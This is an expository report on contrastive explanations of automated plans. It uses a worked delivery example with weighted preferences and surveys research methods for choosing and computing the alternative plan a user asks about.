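# Contrastive explanations of automated plans: why a planner chose one feasible plan over another, and which preferences count as relevant

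## What the planner optimises and what a "why this plan?" question asks

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions will lead from a starting situation to a goal. A program that does this, called a planner, takes a description of the situation, the goal and the available actions, and returns a plan. The plan is a sequence of actions, such as loading a van, driving along a certain road and handing over a parcel. Usually several plans would reach the goal. A planner that optimises scores each one by how well it meets the users' stated wishes, and returns the plan with the best score.

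Someone who expected a different plan may well ask why the planner didn't choose it, especially if it would also have delivered the parcel. A contrastive explanation compares the two plans and identifies the preferences that distinguish them. Philosophers developed the idea to explain ordinary events such as fires, famines and lost races, and computer scientists later borrowed it for programs whose output puzzles the people it affects.

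### Feasible plans and the objective

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. For example, a van has a maximum load, so a route that requires overloading it is unacceptable, however fast it is. A *feasible plan* reaches the goal and breaks no hard constraint, but need not be the best plan. A *preference* is a stated wish that a plan may satisfy or violate, with a penalty for violating it. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a telecommunications network that has to route traffic around a congested port. The limit on delay is a hard constraint. The operator would also like to cap the number of hops between machines, but can relax the cap if no route satisfies everything.

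Whoever sets up the problem decides whether a condition is a hard constraint or a preference. A firm might treat a driver's rest break as a hard constraint, because the law requires it, or as a preference, because the driver can take it later. A hard constraint rules out every plan without the break, whereas a preference only lowers such a plan's score.

Each preference has a *weight*, a number that fixes how much it counts. The *objective* is the function of a plan that the planner maximises or minimises. In its simplest form it is a sum:

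score(p) = w₁s₁(p) + w₂s₂(p) + … + wₙsₙ(p)

Here wᵢ is the weight of preference i, and sᵢ(p) is 1 if plan p satisfies that preference and 0 if it does not. The *chosen plan* is the feasible plan with the highest score. Some planners instead add up the weights of the violated preferences and choose the plan with the lowest total. This gives the same ranking, because that total is the sum of all the weights minus the plan's score. Adding weights assumes that preferences don't interact, so quiet roads add as much to the score when a delivery is late as when it is on time. This assumption is often false, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

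### A delivery with three possible plans

This example is fictional, and its numbers stay the same from here on. A delivery firm's planner uses five weighted preferences and scores a plan by adding the weights of those the plan satisfies. Only three plans are feasible.

| Preference | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive before noon | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Keep to quiet roads | 4 | yes | no | yes |
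| Use the electric van | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Avoid the toll | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Keep the driver's break | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **17** | **9** | **14** |

The planner returns A. The dispatcher, who expected the van to go round the toll road as usual, asks: why A rather than B?

A wins by a wide margin, but B avoids the toll and A does not. Economists and planning researchers call a plan *Pareto-optimal* when no other feasible plan matches it on every preference and beats it on at least one. All three plans in the table pass that test. A fourth plan that only arrived before noon and kept the break would fail, because A does both and also uses quiet roads and the electric van. Anyone could see why the planner had rejected that plan without looking at the weights.

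Whether the planner returns B depends on the weights. If avoiding the toll and keeping the break each weighed 12, B would score 24, A and C would score 23, and the planner would return B. So the dispatcher's question is partly about the road and partly about the weights somebody entered. If every weight is positive, a planner that maximises an additive objective always returns a Pareto-optimal plan, but the weights determine which one.

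### Impossible, or merely worse

The answer to "Why not B?" depends on whether B was feasible. If B was impossible, say because a road it uses was closed, the answer should point to the closure, and the weights would be irrelevant. Čyras and colleagues describe the equivalent for a problem with no solution at all, where the explanation picks out a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together. If B was feasible but scored worse, the answer has to come from the preferences and their weights. This report covers the second case.

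People often confuse an infeasible plan with a feasible one that ranked lower, and say "we couldn't send it that way" of both. A dispatcher who hears that B was impossible will look for a closed road. If B was feasible, she won't find one, and she could have asked for different weights instead. The opposite mistake also wastes time, since changing the weights can't make an infeasible plan feasible.

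For a feasible foil, Čyras and colleagues sketch two forms of answer. One compares the chosen plan with the alternative and shows that the chosen plan does better on some measure. The other lists the properties or goals that the chosen plan achieves and the alternative would miss. In the delivery example, the first answer is "17 against 9", which is correct, but the dispatcher learns almost nothing about her van from it. She begins to learn about it from the second answer, that A arrives before noon, keeps to quiet roads and uses the electric van, and B does none of these.

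### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton called the two sides of a contrastive question the *fact* and the *foil*. The fact is what happened, here the choice of A. The foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind, here B. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, shows how much a good answer depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was an equally good reason to do that.

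Lipton's causal account, *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), opens with the view that people explain a phenomenon by giving its causes. But any event has a great many causes, and most of them explain nothing. Lipton therefore proposed the Difference Condition, under which explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Miller (2018) quotes this condition in a second paper, which formalises contrastive explanation.

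Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates the idea with two patients. Smith developed paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains why he developed paresis and Jones did not.

Lipton rejects the "exclusion" model of contrastive explanation because it cannot account for how changing the foil changes which causes are explanatory. On this model, one explains the fact and then adds that, since the fact occurred, the foil could not. Applied to a planner, the explanation would be that A has the highest score and the planner returns only one plan, so it did not return B. Every step is true, but the dispatcher would get the same explanation if they had asked about C instead.

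Germund Hesslow reached a similar view in *The problem of causal selection* (1988), where he tried to explain why people agree so readily on which of an event's many causes to mention. He argued that a question includes a comparison, often unstated, and that a cause is relevant when it accounts for the difference between the case in question and the cases it is compared with. Miller retells his example of a barn fire. The fire needed oxygen, but barns that did not burn also had oxygen, so oxygen does not explain why this one burned, whereas whatever set it alight does. A condition can therefore be irrelevant either because it played no part in the fire or because it was equally present where there was no fire.

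Hilton (1991), following Hesslow on implicit contrasts, applies the same reasoning to the dropping of the atomic bomb. The war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition for dropping it. But if the two countries are also at war in the contrast case, the war is part of the background and does not explain the bombing.

The driver's break is in the same position when the question is about A and B. It has the largest weight in the table, and it helped A to its 17 points. But B keeps the break too. Subtract one score from the other and the break disappears:

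score(A) − score(B) = 5 + 4 + 2 − 3 = 8

Arriving before noon, quiet roads and the electric van favour A over B, while avoiding the toll favours B. If the foil is C instead, the first three preferences cancel because both plans satisfy them. That leaves the break, with a weight of 6, as the only preference favouring A, against 3 for avoiding the toll. A preference can therefore decide the comparison with one foil and make no difference with another, and its weight alone doesn't show which will happen.

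Lipton's rule does not fit a planner perfectly. Lipton wrote about causes in the history of events, and he conceded that his model works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. Plan B never took place, but it can still be compared with plan A because the same objective applies to both. Anyone with the weights can work out how B would have scored, which is rarely possible with human decisions.

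Miller separates a justification, which shows why a decision is good, from an explanation of how the decision came about. The two can differ for a plan, because a planner may never construct B during its search, and a log of that search would then contain no comparison of A with B. This difference does not matter here if the planner reliably finds the best feasible plan. In that case it chose A over B because A scores higher, however the search ran. If the planner settles for the first decent plan it finds, A still scores higher than B, but that may have had little to do with why the planner stopped at A.

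### Why a contrast needs fewer reasons

The question "why A?" is harder to answer than "why A rather than B?", although it looks simpler. Lipton argued that "why P?", read as "why P rather than not-P?", calls for all the causes of P. Miller illustrates this with a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. The creature's six legs are enough to explain why the program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider". Explaining "beetle" without an alternative to compare it with would mean going through the wings, eyes and everything else that distinguishes beetles from all the other categories.

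In the delivery example, a full answer to "why A?" has to cover every rival. The break explains why A was chosen over C. Noon, quiet roads and the van together outweigh the toll, which explains why A was chosen over B. The answer must also include the claim that no fourth plan was feasible, which is the hardest part to check because it concerns the entire road network. With B as the foil, the answer can leave out C, the break and the claim about a fourth plan. This shortens the answer only a little when there are three plans, but a realistic routing problem can have millions of feasible plans, and a dispatcher could not read a complete answer.

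Lipton gives a further reason for naming a foil. Asking why something happened often means asking what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened, and that question is usually too vague to answer. If the planner had not returned A, the toll might have weighed more than the break, in which case C would have won, or a bridge on A's route might have been down. A specific foil narrows the question by identifying which alternative to consider, which Lipton calls focussing, and by holding constant whatever the two cases share, which he calls fixing. Asking about B holds the break constant and directs attention to the four preferences on which A and B differ.

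Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no implied foil. In their view, people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and the answer should be an unbroken causal chain with no comparison in it. For example, a new employee who asks "why this route?" may simply want to hear how routing works. Van Bouwel and Weber think people typically ask contrastive questions when they have met something unexpected, as the dispatcher has.

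Even when the foil is specified, fact and foil usually differ in more than one respect. Lipton left open what an explanation requires when there are several differences, including ones that work in opposite directions. A and B differ in four preferences, of which three favour one plan and one favours the other. Researchers have proposed several standards for deciding which of these preferences an explanation should mention, and the standards give different results for A and B.

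### What the dispatcher may want

People usually ask such a question because the plan surprised them, which does not imply that anything has gone wrong. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out that people may well be surprised when a toddler makes an optimal chess move. The dispatcher may only want to understand the plan so that the next one surprises her less, and hearing that B arrives after noon might be enough.

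Or the dispatcher may want to change the plan. Lipton's example is a car that belches black smoke. A complete account of the smoke's causes would be a poor guide to repair, since many of them also make the car run, and removing the wrong one would stop the engine. The owner needs to know what separates a smoking car from one that runs normally. Similarly, a dispatcher who would still like to send the van by B needs to know what she would be giving up.

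Third, the dispatcher may doubt the objective itself. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that a system's estimate of people's preferences always differs from what they truly prefer, and that a dialogue about explanations lets people correct the estimate. An explanation can therefore sometimes expose a wrong objective. For example, if the dispatcher is told that quiet roads count for 4 and the toll for 3, she may reply that the toll comes out of her budget and that nobody has ever complained about the noise.

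## Turning a user's question into an alternative plan

The dispatcher could ask about plan B because the table listed it. In practice, a planner returns a single plan, and she is more likely to ask, "Why not the toll-free road?" Her question specifies only the road, so the rest of the alternative plan must be filled in before the two plans can be compared.

The planner can do this itself, if the question goes back to it as a new problem. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, divide the work into five steps. For the dispatcher they would run as follows:

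1. The dispatcher asks why the van takes the toll road.
2. The system translates her question into a constraint that the chosen plan breaks: the van must not use the toll road.
3. It adds this constraint to the planning problem.
4. The planner solves the altered problem and returns a new plan.
5. The system compares the new plan with the chosen one and shows her how they differ.

A menu, a parser or a language model can do the translation in step 2. If the dispatcher has no alternative in mind, the system has to pick one for her, which is a separate task.

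Step 3 turns a preference into a hard constraint for one question only. The weights don't change, so the two plans' scores remain comparable. The constraint can only remove plans, so the planner could have returned the new plan the first time. Krarup and colleagues check this by using a validator to test each new plan against the original problem. The user can then ask about the new plan, adding a second constraint to the first, and continue until she accepts one of the plans or gives up.

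### What people ask about plans

To find out which constraints were worth building, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people with no background in planning and showed them three animated plans. In the first, a family crossed a river by boat; in the second, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages; and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question that occurred to them, although for the second and third they could ask only about decisions in the plan. The researchers classed 151 of the 168 questions (89.9%) as contrastive questions about the plan and sorted these by form.

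| Form of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why use this action, rather than not use it? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why not use this action? | 17 |
| Why this order, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Why at this time, rather than earlier, later or within some period? | 14 |

The 89.9% depends partly on how the researchers coded the answers. When a participant asked why something happened without naming an alternative, the researchers took the alternative to be that it did not happen. Van Bouwel and Weber would probably say that some of those questions had no foil. The table does show that people specify little of an alternative. Only 35 questions named a different action that the participant had expected instead of the planned one, and none of the categories covers a complete rival plan.

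### One question compiled in full

Krarup and colleagues *compile* each kind of question, meaning that they rewrite the constraint in PDDL2.1, a standard notation for planning problems that involve time and quantities. An ordinary planner that accepts PDDL2.1 can then solve the altered problem without any change to its code.

Their example is a warehouse with six shelves, two pallets and two robots, Tom and Jerry. The robots must move the first pallet to shelf 6 and the second from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and the two cannot be at the same shelf at the same time. In the original plan, Tom sets up the shelves, Jerry carries both pallets, and the work takes 20.003 minutes. Tom passes shelf 6 early, while the second pallet is still there, so a user asks why Tom doesn't load it.

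The compilation makes three changes. It introduces a new kind of fact, *has-done-load(robot, pallet, shelf)*, which is false for every combination at the start. It replaces the loading action with a copy that has one extra effect: when a robot finishes loading a pallet at a shelf, the matching fact becomes true. Finally, it extends the goal G:

G′ = G ∪ {has-done-load(Tom, pallet 2, shelf 6)}

The planner now can't reach the goal unless Tom loads that pallet at that shelf. It returns a plan in which Tom sets up both shelves, goes back to shelf 6 for the pallet and delivers it, while Jerry waits one shelf away with the other pallet. This plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer than the original plan.

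Forbidding an action uses the opposite encoding. A fact meaning "not yet done" is true at the start, the action deletes it, and the goal requires it to be true at the end. The dispatcher's question about the toll road would compile this way.

A planner can satisfy such a constraint without putting the requested action to any use. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to set up shelf 4, which no delivery needed, the new plan had him set it up and then continued with the original plan. They wrote a stricter compilation in which the requested action has to contribute to a goal. The planner then produced a 29.003-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. A user who sees only that her suggestion adds nine minutes may conclude that it was a bad one, even though the planner never found a sensible use for it.

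### What the extra solving costs

An explanation that takes far longer to compute than the plan is of little use in a conversation. Krarup and colleagues therefore generated 840 random questions about twelve benchmark problems, which involved lifts, stacked crates and the work schedule of a space station crew. The planner had three minutes for each question, or six on one hard problem. The median increase in planning time was under 4 seconds for every problem. Some constraints made the search much quicker, and one cut 245 seconds from an original planning time of 245.06 seconds.

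These times are for the first plan the planner found, which need not be a good one, and they exclude the 86 questions for which it found no plan. Failures were unevenly spread across question types. The planner found no plan for 30 of the 120 questions that removed an action, and half of the participants' contrastive questions asked for this kind of change. Random questions of this type may be harder than human ones, since a person is less likely to ask the planner to remove a necessary step.

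In a second experiment, the researchers applied twelve random questions cumulatively to each of 30 problems. After the twelfth question, the planner could still solve 20 of the 30 problems within five minutes. When it failed, the cause was usually one particular constraint rather than the growing number of constraints.

### The toll-free road is not a plan

"Avoid the toll" is a property, and two of the three feasible delivery plans have it: B, with 9 points, and C, with 14. When the planner solves the problem again with the toll road forbidden, it returns C. The comparison is then between A and C:

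score(A) − score(C) = 6 − 3 = 3

The dispatcher concludes from this that avoiding the toll would make the driver miss a break. But she was thinking of B, the usual detour, on which the driver keeps the break. Although the explanation is true of C, it is false of B and doesn't mention any of B's actual drawbacks.

C is still a useful plan to show the dispatcher. It is the best toll-free plan and scores 3 points less than A, so avoiding the toll means losing at least 3 points. B scores 8 points less than A, but 5 of those points are not due to avoiding the toll, since C avoids it too and scores 5 more than B. Answering with C settles whether any toll-free plan could have won, but the dispatcher may not recognise it as her plan.

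She can get B by adding a second constraint. If the planner must avoid the toll and keep the driver's break, C is ruled out and only B is left. Krarup and colleagues point out that for any valid plan, some series of constraints will single it out. But a user who doesn't know that the planner has substituted a better foil has no reason to add another constraint.

Which of the two to fix depends on what the dispatcher wants to find out. Fixing the whole plan makes sense when it already exists, for instance as last week's route or a plan she drew up by hand. The system then only has to check the plan against the hard constraints and add up its score, without searching. The whole plan is also the right foil when she doubts the weights. Comparing A with B shows her that an early arrival, quiet roads and the electric van together count for more than the toll, and she may disagree. If the system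 replaces B with C without telling her, she won't see that trade-off.

Fixing only the property makes sense when the user would accept any plan that has it, for example because her toll budget has run out. It also makes sense when she has only the toll-free road in mind, because filling in the rest of the plan badly would make her idea look worse than it is. If the system can't tell which she means, it can show her the new plan before explaining anything and ask whether it is what she was thinking of.

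The exact form of the constraint also matters, because a user may learn that her idea takes longer or that it is impossible, depending on how she asks. In the warehouse, requiring Tom to load the second pallet at some point gives the 23.502-minute plan, which is three and a half minutes longer than the original. Krarup and colleagues also compile the question of why Tom sets up shelf 6 rather than loading the pallet. This compilation keeps the original plan up to that moment, replaces the one action and plans again from there. The resulting problem has no solution, because both robots are holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot can't set up a shelf while it is carrying something.

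### Questions in temporal logic

The warehouse system offers a fixed set of question types. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) allows a much wider range by writing both the objectives and the questions in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The planner works in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action moves the world from one state to another, usually with some element of chance. The explanation method, however, requires every action to have a single certain outcome, because it must identify one definite alternative.

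Each objective has a weight and a priority. Weights settle trade-offs among objectives of equal priority, but no number of lower-priority objectives can outweigh a higher-priority one. To answer "why did X happen?", the method first checks that X did happen. It then solves the problem with "not X" as the only objective, to see whether X was avoidable. If it was, the method adds "not X" to the original objectives, gives it the highest priority, and solves again. The result is the best available course of action without X, which the system compares with what the agent did, objective by objective.

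In the main example, a robot goes shopping with enough money for a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. It should leave with as many things as possible, but not stealing has higher priority. It buys the glasses. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the system corrects the premise and replies that it bought the glasses. If the user asks why it didn't buy everything, the system replies that this was impossible. Only the third question, why the robot didn't leave the shop with everything, needs a foil. The planner finds a way to do that, by buying the watch and stealing the glasses, and the system replies that this would have broken more important rules.

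Checking first that the question's premise is true and that "not X" is possible avoids a misleading comparison. However, "not X" is a property, like the toll constraint, and the method always answers with the best plan that has it. Kasenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They cite an earlier study in which people rated the system's dialogue as more intelligible than two alternatives, but all three versions used the same explanation algorithm and differed mainly in their wording, so the ratings don't measure whether the foil was well chosen.

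### The best alternative or the nearest one

When many plans have the requested property, the highest-scoring one may be very different from the plan the user is looking at. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, presented at the planning conference ICAPS in 2024, make this choice explicit. They deal with problems in which one central program decides for many people, such as who gets space in a shared depot or who sits where at a wedding. Their method, CMAOE, enforces the property as a constraint and then minimises

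α f(x′) + β z

where f(x′) is the original objective for the new solution x′, written so that lower is better, and z measures how many decisions have changed. If α is much larger than β, the program returns the best solution with the property, and among equally good ones the nearest. If β is much larger, it returns the nearest solution, and among equally near ones the best.

In one example, Alice asks why the depot has no room for her bed. The program forces her bed in and solves again, and the only change is that Bob's bed comes out. Bob values his bed at 4 and Alice values hers at 2, so the swap would lower the group's total value by 2.

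Zehtabi and colleagues ran both settings on 100 questions in each of four kinds of problem. The two settings gave foils of the same quality and with the same number of changes for 67 of the depot questions, 39 of the seating questions and 30 of the task-allocation questions, but for only 9 of the vehicle-routing questions. The choice of setting therefore matters for a delivery firm. By their own count, the two settings came within 30% of each other on 189 of the 400 questions, which is under half, yet they conclude that the difference is small in most cases.

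It would not have returned plan B. C differs from A on two preferences and B differs from A on four, so by this count C is the nearest toll-free plan to A as well as the best. CMAOE instead counts changed decisions, such as which vehicle visits which address, and the table doesn't record those. Neither setting searches for the plan the user has in mind.

The researchers tested the explanations on 207 computer science students, each given a deliberately unfavourable outcome. In the depot problem, students who saw the full list of changes rated their satisfaction with the outcome at 2.77 out of 5 on average, against 1.58 for those who read only "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". They were also less inclined to complain. This is evidence that the explanations made people feel better about a decision, which is welcome if the decision was sound but could also discourage justified complaints.

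### Testing whether the alternative is feasible

CMAOE assumes that the problem still has a solution once the user's property is in force. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It deals with teams of robots, where a planner decides which robot does which task, in what order, and by what path. The user proposes a different allocation of robots to tasks, and the planner computes the resulting schedule and paths. The user therefore specifies only the foil's allocation, which suits an operator who knows which robot she would have sent but hasn't worked out the timetable.

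The system first tests whether the proposal is feasible. If it isn't, the explanation gives the reason: a robot lacks a capability its task needs, a task would have to start before another that must precede it, or no path exists. If the proposal is feasible, the explanation compares how long the two solutions take, overall and for each robot and task, and leaves out differences below about 10%.

Schneider and colleagues compared this system, CE-MRS, with CMAOE in a study of 22 people, half of whom used each system. The participants reviewed six rescue scenarios with four robots and seven tasks. In four of them, the researchers had planted five errors in the problem description, such as a wrong speed or a missing capability, which they had to find and correct. Participants who used CE-MRS fixed 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for those who used CMAOE. They also made fewer unnecessary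 corrections, with an average of 1.33 compared with 5.24.

Part of this gap comes from infeasible foils. When an incorrectly specified capability ruled out the user's proposal, CMAOE could report only that the proposal couldn't run, while CE-MRS listed what the robots could do and what the task required, so the user could see the error. CE-MRS showed no such advantage when participants were asked at the end whether the problem description was now correct. Its group was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the CMAOE group. Most participants in both groups left at least one error uncorrected, so an explanation that helps someone repair a model may not help them tell when the repair is complete.

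### Signs that the comparison has gone wrong

If the planner returns no alternative, the constraint may be impossible to meet, or the planner may only have run out of time, and the user should know which. In the study by Krarup and colleagues, 86 questions went unanswered, and none of their constraints was proved impossible to meet, so an honest answer would have been "The planner found no such plan in three minutes". When a constraint is certain to be impossible, the explanation should name the conflict. Suppose the dispatcher, after several rounds of questions, requires a plan that avoids the toll, arrives before noon and keeps the driver's break. Plan C avoids the toll and arrives before noon, A arrives before noon and keeps the break, and B keeps the break and avoids the toll, but no plan can do all three, so she has to give one up.

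A foil may also score better than the chosen plan. If the planner had found the best feasible plan in the first place, this couldn't happen, since the constraint only takes plans away:

best score with the constraint ≤ best score without it

Suppose the planner had stopped early and returned C. The dispatcher asks why the driver loses the break, so the planner solves the problem again with the break required and returns A, which scores 17 points against C's 14. The system then has no good reason for having chosen C over A, and it shouldn't invent one. Krarup and colleagues recommend acknowledging that the new plan appears to be better and showing why. On their harder problems, adding a constraint often produced a better plan. In the most extreme case, a randomly chosen constraint shortened a plan of about 256 time units by nearly 85. Such a result exposes a weakness in the search and is not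 evidence that the objective is misaligned.

The hardest failure to notice occurs when the solver stops early while searching for the foil. Suppose the dispatcher asks for any plan without the toll and the planner, short of time, returns B instead of C. B scores less than A, as a foil should, so the result looks plausible. But avoiding the toll now appears to lower the score by 8 points when it really lowers it by 3, and the dispatcher may drop an idea she would have pursued had she known the smaller figure. Many optimisation solvers report a bound on the best possible score, which the explanation can use. If the solver has found B and proved that no toll-free plan scores above 15, then avoiding the toll lowers the score by at least 2 points and at most 8, and the dispatcher can decide whether to let the solver run longer.

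## Choosing an alternative when the user has none in mind

A dispatcher who asks only "Why this plan?" names no alternative, so the system has to pick the foil itself to give a contrastive answer. Its choice determines which trade-offs she sees. If it picks C, she learns that the driver's break counts for more than the toll. If it picks B, she learns that arriving before noon, quiet roads and the electric van together count for more than the toll, but she learns nothing about the break. If it picks a plan that is worse than A on some preferences and better on none, its answer is true, like the other two, but shows her no trade-off.

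### One alternative for each concern

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) have the planner look for one alternative plan for each thing the user might care about. Their example is a robot that drives through a building and should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of areas where people work.

The system can explain a trade-off in the user's terms only if the planner's costs correspond to those terms. The designer therefore labels each location as public, semi-private or private, which determines how intrusive the robot is there. Each move has a distance and a density of obstacles, which determine the travel time and the risk of a collision. From these labels, a function QAᵢ(s, a) gives the expected amount of concern i that the robot incurs by taking action a in state s. The planner minimises a weighted sum of these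 amounts over the whole journey:

C(s, a) = k₁QA₁(s, a) + k₂QA₂(s, a) + … + kₙQAₙ(s, a)

The weights k are all positive. The delivery objective works the same way, except that it adds up satisfied preferences and maximises the total.

The system can report travel time in its natural unit and collisions as an expected number. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the designer makes up penalties for it. A total of 7 penalty points would mean nothing to a user, so the explanation instead gives the number of places where the robot is not intrusive, somewhat intrusive or very intrusive.

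Because the robot's actions can have uncertain outcomes, the planner returns a policy, which fixes an action for every state the robot might reach. The system then takes the concerns one at a time. Suppose that concern i is travel time and the chosen policy takes Dᵢ minutes. The system picks an improvement δᵢ, sets the target θᵢ = Dᵢ − δᵢ, and has the planner solve a second problem:

minimise Σⱼ≠ᵢ kⱼCⱼ + k′ᵢCᵢ, subject to expected QAᵢ ≤ θᵢ

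Here Cⱼ is the cost of concern j after rescaling, and k′ᵢ is a small weight that replaces the original kᵢ. Because the constraint now covers travel time, the planner can focus on minimizing any increase in collision and intrusiveness costs. If k′ᵢ were zero, the planner might return the slower of two routes that were equally safe and equally unobtrusive. A positive weight makes it return the faster one, so the alternative is Pareto-optimal.

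Sukkerd and colleagues also require the alternative to assign one action to each state. Linear programming, the standard method for such constrained problems, can return a policy that chooses between two corridors at random. That policy is hard to describe and makes little sense for a journey the robot will make once. Excluding random policies turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Mixed-integer programs are generally much harder to solve than linear ones.

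The explanation follows a template that covers what the robot could improve and by how much, the route that would achieve this, what would get worse and by how much, and the conclusion that the gain isn't worth the loss. In *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, a talk on the same work, Garlan (2021) gives an example with two corridors. The robot plans to use Corridor A, which takes 2 minutes with a 0.05 probability of collision. Corridor B would take 1 minute but raise the probability to 0.2, and the robot rejects it because the minute saved isn't worth the extra risk. For a concern that doesn't conflict with any other, the explanation is just that the plan already achieves the best possible value.

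### How large an improvement to ask for

Suppose a third corridor would save five seconds and raise the probability of collision from 0.05 to 0.051. If δ is very small, the planner may return this corridor, and the user learns little from the comparison. Garlan makes the same point about alternatives with very similar values. If δ is one minute, the planner returns Corridor B. If δ is 90 seconds, no corridor is fast enough, and a carelessly written system would report that the travel time can't be improved.

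To avoid this, Sukkerd and colleagues make the target a soft constraint. A new variable vᵢ measures how far the alternative falls short of the target, and the planner adds a penalty for the shortfall to the costs it is minimising. The constraints become

expected QAᵢ ≤ Dᵢ, expected QAᵢ − vᵢ ≤ θᵢ, and vᵢ ≥ 0

Any policy that is no slower than the original now qualifies, and the penalty pushes the planner towards the target. The size of the penalty needs tuning because, if it is too small, the planner's best solution is still the original policy, which satisfies all three constraints but offers no contrast. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of penalty and target open, though they suggest the target could come from a user's question.

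Asking for a very large improvement causes a different problem. The fastest possible route might run past every private office in the building. Most users would agree that this isn't worth it, but they still wouldn't know whether a moderate time saving would have been worthwhile.

The planner may also return an alternative it could never have chosen under any weights. Suppose three routes have time and intrusiveness costs of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). All three are Pareto-optimal. With both weights set to 1, the middle route has a total cost of 12 and the other two have a total of 10. Moving weight from one concern to the other lowers the total for one of the extreme routes, but not for the middle one. But if the planner has chosen the slowest route and the system asks for a slightly faster one, it will get the middle route. A user who prefers that route can't get it by adjusting the weights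 and would have to add a constraint.

### The toll and the driver's break

Each delivery preference is either satisfied or not, so there is no improvement size to choose. Plan A already satisfies four of the five, which leaves only the toll to improve. With the toll forbidden, the planner returns C, as it did when the dispatcher asked "Why not the toll-free road?", but this time she didn't need to know what to ask. She learns that the van could avoid the toll by taking C, but the driver would then miss the break, and avoiding the toll isn't worth missing it.

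She would get the same explanation if arriving before noon had a weight of 50 instead of 5. A and C both arrive before noon, use quiet roads and take the electric van, so the weights of these preferences don't affect the comparison. Since A can't improve on any other preference, the method produces no second foil that would bring these preferences into the explanation.

### Taking every possible alternative

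Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, avoids choosing a single foil. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that selects its actions from a tree of goals and ready-made ways of achieving them. The reasons in its explanations are goals, conditions that did or did not hold, and preferences between options. When a question names a foil, Winikoff's method leaves out reasons that don't help to explain why the agent did one thing rather than the other. When the question names none, it combines the answers for every valid foil:

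reasons for X = union, over all valid foils F, of the reasons for X rather than F

A reason is therefore omitted only if it is irrelevant to every foil. A valid foil is an action that the agent could have taken in place of X but didn't. Finding these actions directly would mean exploring many alternative courses of action, so Winikoff uses a quicker test. X and the foil must lie under different options of the same choice in the tree, and each must be a possible first step of its option.

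In Winikoff's example, an agent can use a staff card to get free coffee from a kitchen, get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or buy good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, including that Ann is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it didn't get a colleague's card instead, only two reasons remain, that it had its own card and that it prefers using that one. But going to the shop is also a valid foil, and all six reasons help to explain why the agent didn't do that. When the question names no foil, the union of the reasons for all valid foils is therefore the full answer again.

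In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, Winikoff found that contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same length once the full explanation had more than ten reasons. That result is for a single named foil, and the coffee example shows how the union can lose this brevity.

The same thing happens with the delivery. Three preferences favour A over B, and the break favours A over C, so the union contains all four preferences that A satisfies. The dispatcher can't tell from this list that the break is no reason to prefer A to B. In a larger problem, the list would include every preference that A satisfies and at least one other feasible plan violates. The planner could find these with one search per preference, without comparing A with every other plan, but with millions of feasible plans the list would include nearly every preference that A satisfies.

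A long list at least guards against picking the wrong foil. In another of Winikoff's examples, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains that it did so because it had a spatula. The alternative here is tossing the pancake. Both ways of flipping require the first side to be cooked, so the method leaves that condition out of the explanation. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then, and not a minute later, would get no answer. Participants in Winikoff's user study tended to prefer the full explanation in this case. Winikoff suggests the unexpected foil as a plausible reason, but the study didn't test this.

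### Predicting what the person would have chosen

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, try to predict the foil. In their task, people choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The system scores each exercise with a weighted sum that covers its intensity and the person's goals and preferences. It has two sets of weights, one learned from an exercise scientist's rankings and the other from 100 choices by 20 members of the public.

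The system recommends the exercise that scores highest on the expert's weights. The foil is the remaining exercise that scores highest on the public's weights. The system then compares the two using the expert's weights, and GPT-4 turns the differences into prose. For example, Natalie is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates and adds that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

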